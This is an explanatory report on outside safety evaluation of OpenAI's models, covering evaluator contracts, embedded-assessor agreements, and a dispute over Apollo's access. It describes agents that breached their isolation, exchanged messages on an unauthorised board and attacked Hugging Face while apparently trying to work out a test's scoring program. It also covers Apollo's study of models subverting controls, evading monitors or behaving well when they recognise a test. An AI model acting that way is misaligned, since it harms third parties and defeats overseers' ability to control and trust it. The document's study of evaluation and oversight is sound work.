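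Her contract therefore matters at least as much as her skill, and four of its terms matter most. The first is what she may access. At the company that makes Ledger, the bookkeeping program, the engineer gave her manager the error rate by phone, so an evaluator who could read only the test log would not find it, while one who could talk to the engineer might. The second is who chooses the questions, because a company that writes them can steer her toward subjects on which it expects to do well. The third is whether the company may redact her report. Redaction protects trade secrets, but the company can also use it to remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing. The fourth is whether she may report that the company refused a request. If she may not, readers may mistake a gap in her report for a clean result.

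### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to the logs of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators had at most 37 days between when OpenAI traced the attack and METR's report of 26 August. METR called the investigation "brief".

METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did to its systems, but it had no access to their reasoning. OpenAI might have disclosed some of this without METR, but readers would have had only the company's interpretation.

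Because the attack was already public, the investigation is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would invite outsiders to study a problem nobody else knew about. METR later asked to analyse other internal incidents and proposed a broad survey of misalignment, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has so far agreed to something narrower.

### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on the day California sued it. Staff from these organisations would become "embedded assessors". OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as linking the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that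 OpenAI and other technology companies had signed in September.

| Organisation | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI decides which employees it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
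| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose which run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, METR would examine. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, so it has a good chance of finding faults there that OpenAI missed, but it has no way to discover whether another run went worse. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of the company's monitors, though they have not settled its scope.

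Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI employees. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment, although OpenAI will pay for computing.

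The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get an unredacted copy of Transluce's complete findings, and OpenAI can't prevent this. That would make it hard for the directors to claim later that they hadn't been told. But the public won't see any results about internal models, where an evaluator could contribute the most.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which California accuses it of breaking. An assessor could still discover a breach by accident.

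### Apollo's terms

Apollo has agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that keep it, or its successors, in line with its developer's intentions. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these controls.
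- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI's monitors could detect it.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the training claim and one on the other three claims. Each will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

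A similar rule covers what Apollo can see. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Outsiders can seldom check whether OpenAI keeps these promises, because they concern its reasons. Almost any record of how a company trains its models contains intellectual property, so OpenAI could nearly always give an acceptable reason for withholding an embarrassing record, and it might even believe that reason. Apollo's right to tell readers about refusals and redactions therefore protects the public better than OpenAI's promise about its reasons.

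The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

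There is a good case for the attestation rule. An employee speaking informally may misunderstand a test or repeat a rumour, whereas a formal statement commits the company. If OpenAI attested to something false, a regulator could use the statement against it.

But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ran an alarming test in the spring and agreed not to write it up. Apollo has no log to find, so it can publish the result only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo reproduces it. Unless the engineer is on the approved list, OpenAI will also learn that she made contact. After the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni, she may well decide to keep quiet. Apollo's terms therefore work much better for recorded findings than for unrecorded ones.

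Under the Saranac contract, the asbestos companies owned the results and decided whether anyone could publish them. Apollo, by contrast, writes and publishes its own conclusions, and OpenAI controls only part of the evidence.

### The September promises

On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". But Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, the safety group whose researchers reported the hijacked German wiki, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

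Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Both men have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main point.

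OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Caution is reasonable after the alleged bugging of an executives' meeting room, since every additional outsider with full access could leak or steal something.

"Employee-like" is also a vague standard. METR's staff will read the raw records of OpenAI's largest training run, which most employees probably can't. But an ordinary employee can ask a colleague an idle question or come across a discussion she wasn't looking for. Frances Haugen found Meta's Instagram slides that way.

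Before it signed, Apollo Research had argued for full access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026). It pointed out that outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests miss what earlier versions did inside the company and show little about the company's own procedures. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. To detect this, an evaluator needs training records. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown test on o3, said that only such records can show whether a developer had trained a model to do well on a shutdown test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

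Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators first, but TecnoAndroid reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on the idea. Anthropic already had a narrower arrangement, in which outsiders review its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over who the reviewers are, which is an advantage over OpenAI's scheme, where the company approves the individual Transluce staff who will assess it. However, the reviewers start from what Anthropic has chosen to write.

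### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend, according to Infobae's Spanish summary of the report.

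Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He also said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Another OpenAI employee said the disputed "part" was the complete training run of a forthcoming frontier model, according to Elbadil's Arabic report *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026).

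The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because they disagree about whether the material is enough rather than where it came from. Chen confirmed that it comes from one reinforcement learning run, which is one phase of one model's training and the largest such run OpenAI has done.

The initial access Chen described may be a good start for testing the claim about training incentives, although a developer could create a bad incentive in another phase or another model. It is a poor basis for testing the claim that models have never attempted subversion while staff were using them, because Apollo needs records of everyday use across several models for that. OpenAI's plan has two stages, so those records may come later. But Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

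Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Still, Meinke complained within three weeks of the announcement, while his team was still negotiating access. Chen's answer was much milder than the lawyer's letter Philip Morris sent DeNoble. But Chen controls access that Apollo still wants, and an evaluator in that position has a reason to complain less next time.

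### What to look for in Apollo's final report

Evaluators have published the limits of their work. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, *Scheming research*, records only that Apollo declined to provide a formal one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, leaving the public with only the company's word that they did. Such notices stop readers from assuming that a model passed, but they don't always explain what went wrong.

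A better example is METR's (2025) published review of OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. METR listed each of its recommendations beside what OpenAI had done about it, and judged that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. In one case, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated what models could do, then reran every model on it.

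A clause in the same form would show that Apollo's arrangement works. It would name a record or interview that Apollo requested, OpenAI's answer, and what Apollo could or could not conclude as a result. A general remark that access was limited would not be enough, because OpenAI could dispute it, as Chen disputed Meinke's. The most convincing clause would describe a record that OpenAI handed over and an unfavourable conclusion that Apollo drew from it.

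Apollo can request only what it knows about, though, and some of the most important records may be known only to people outside the approved list. The report should therefore also disclose how many employees outside the list approached the team and how many of them OpenAI allowed the team to interview.
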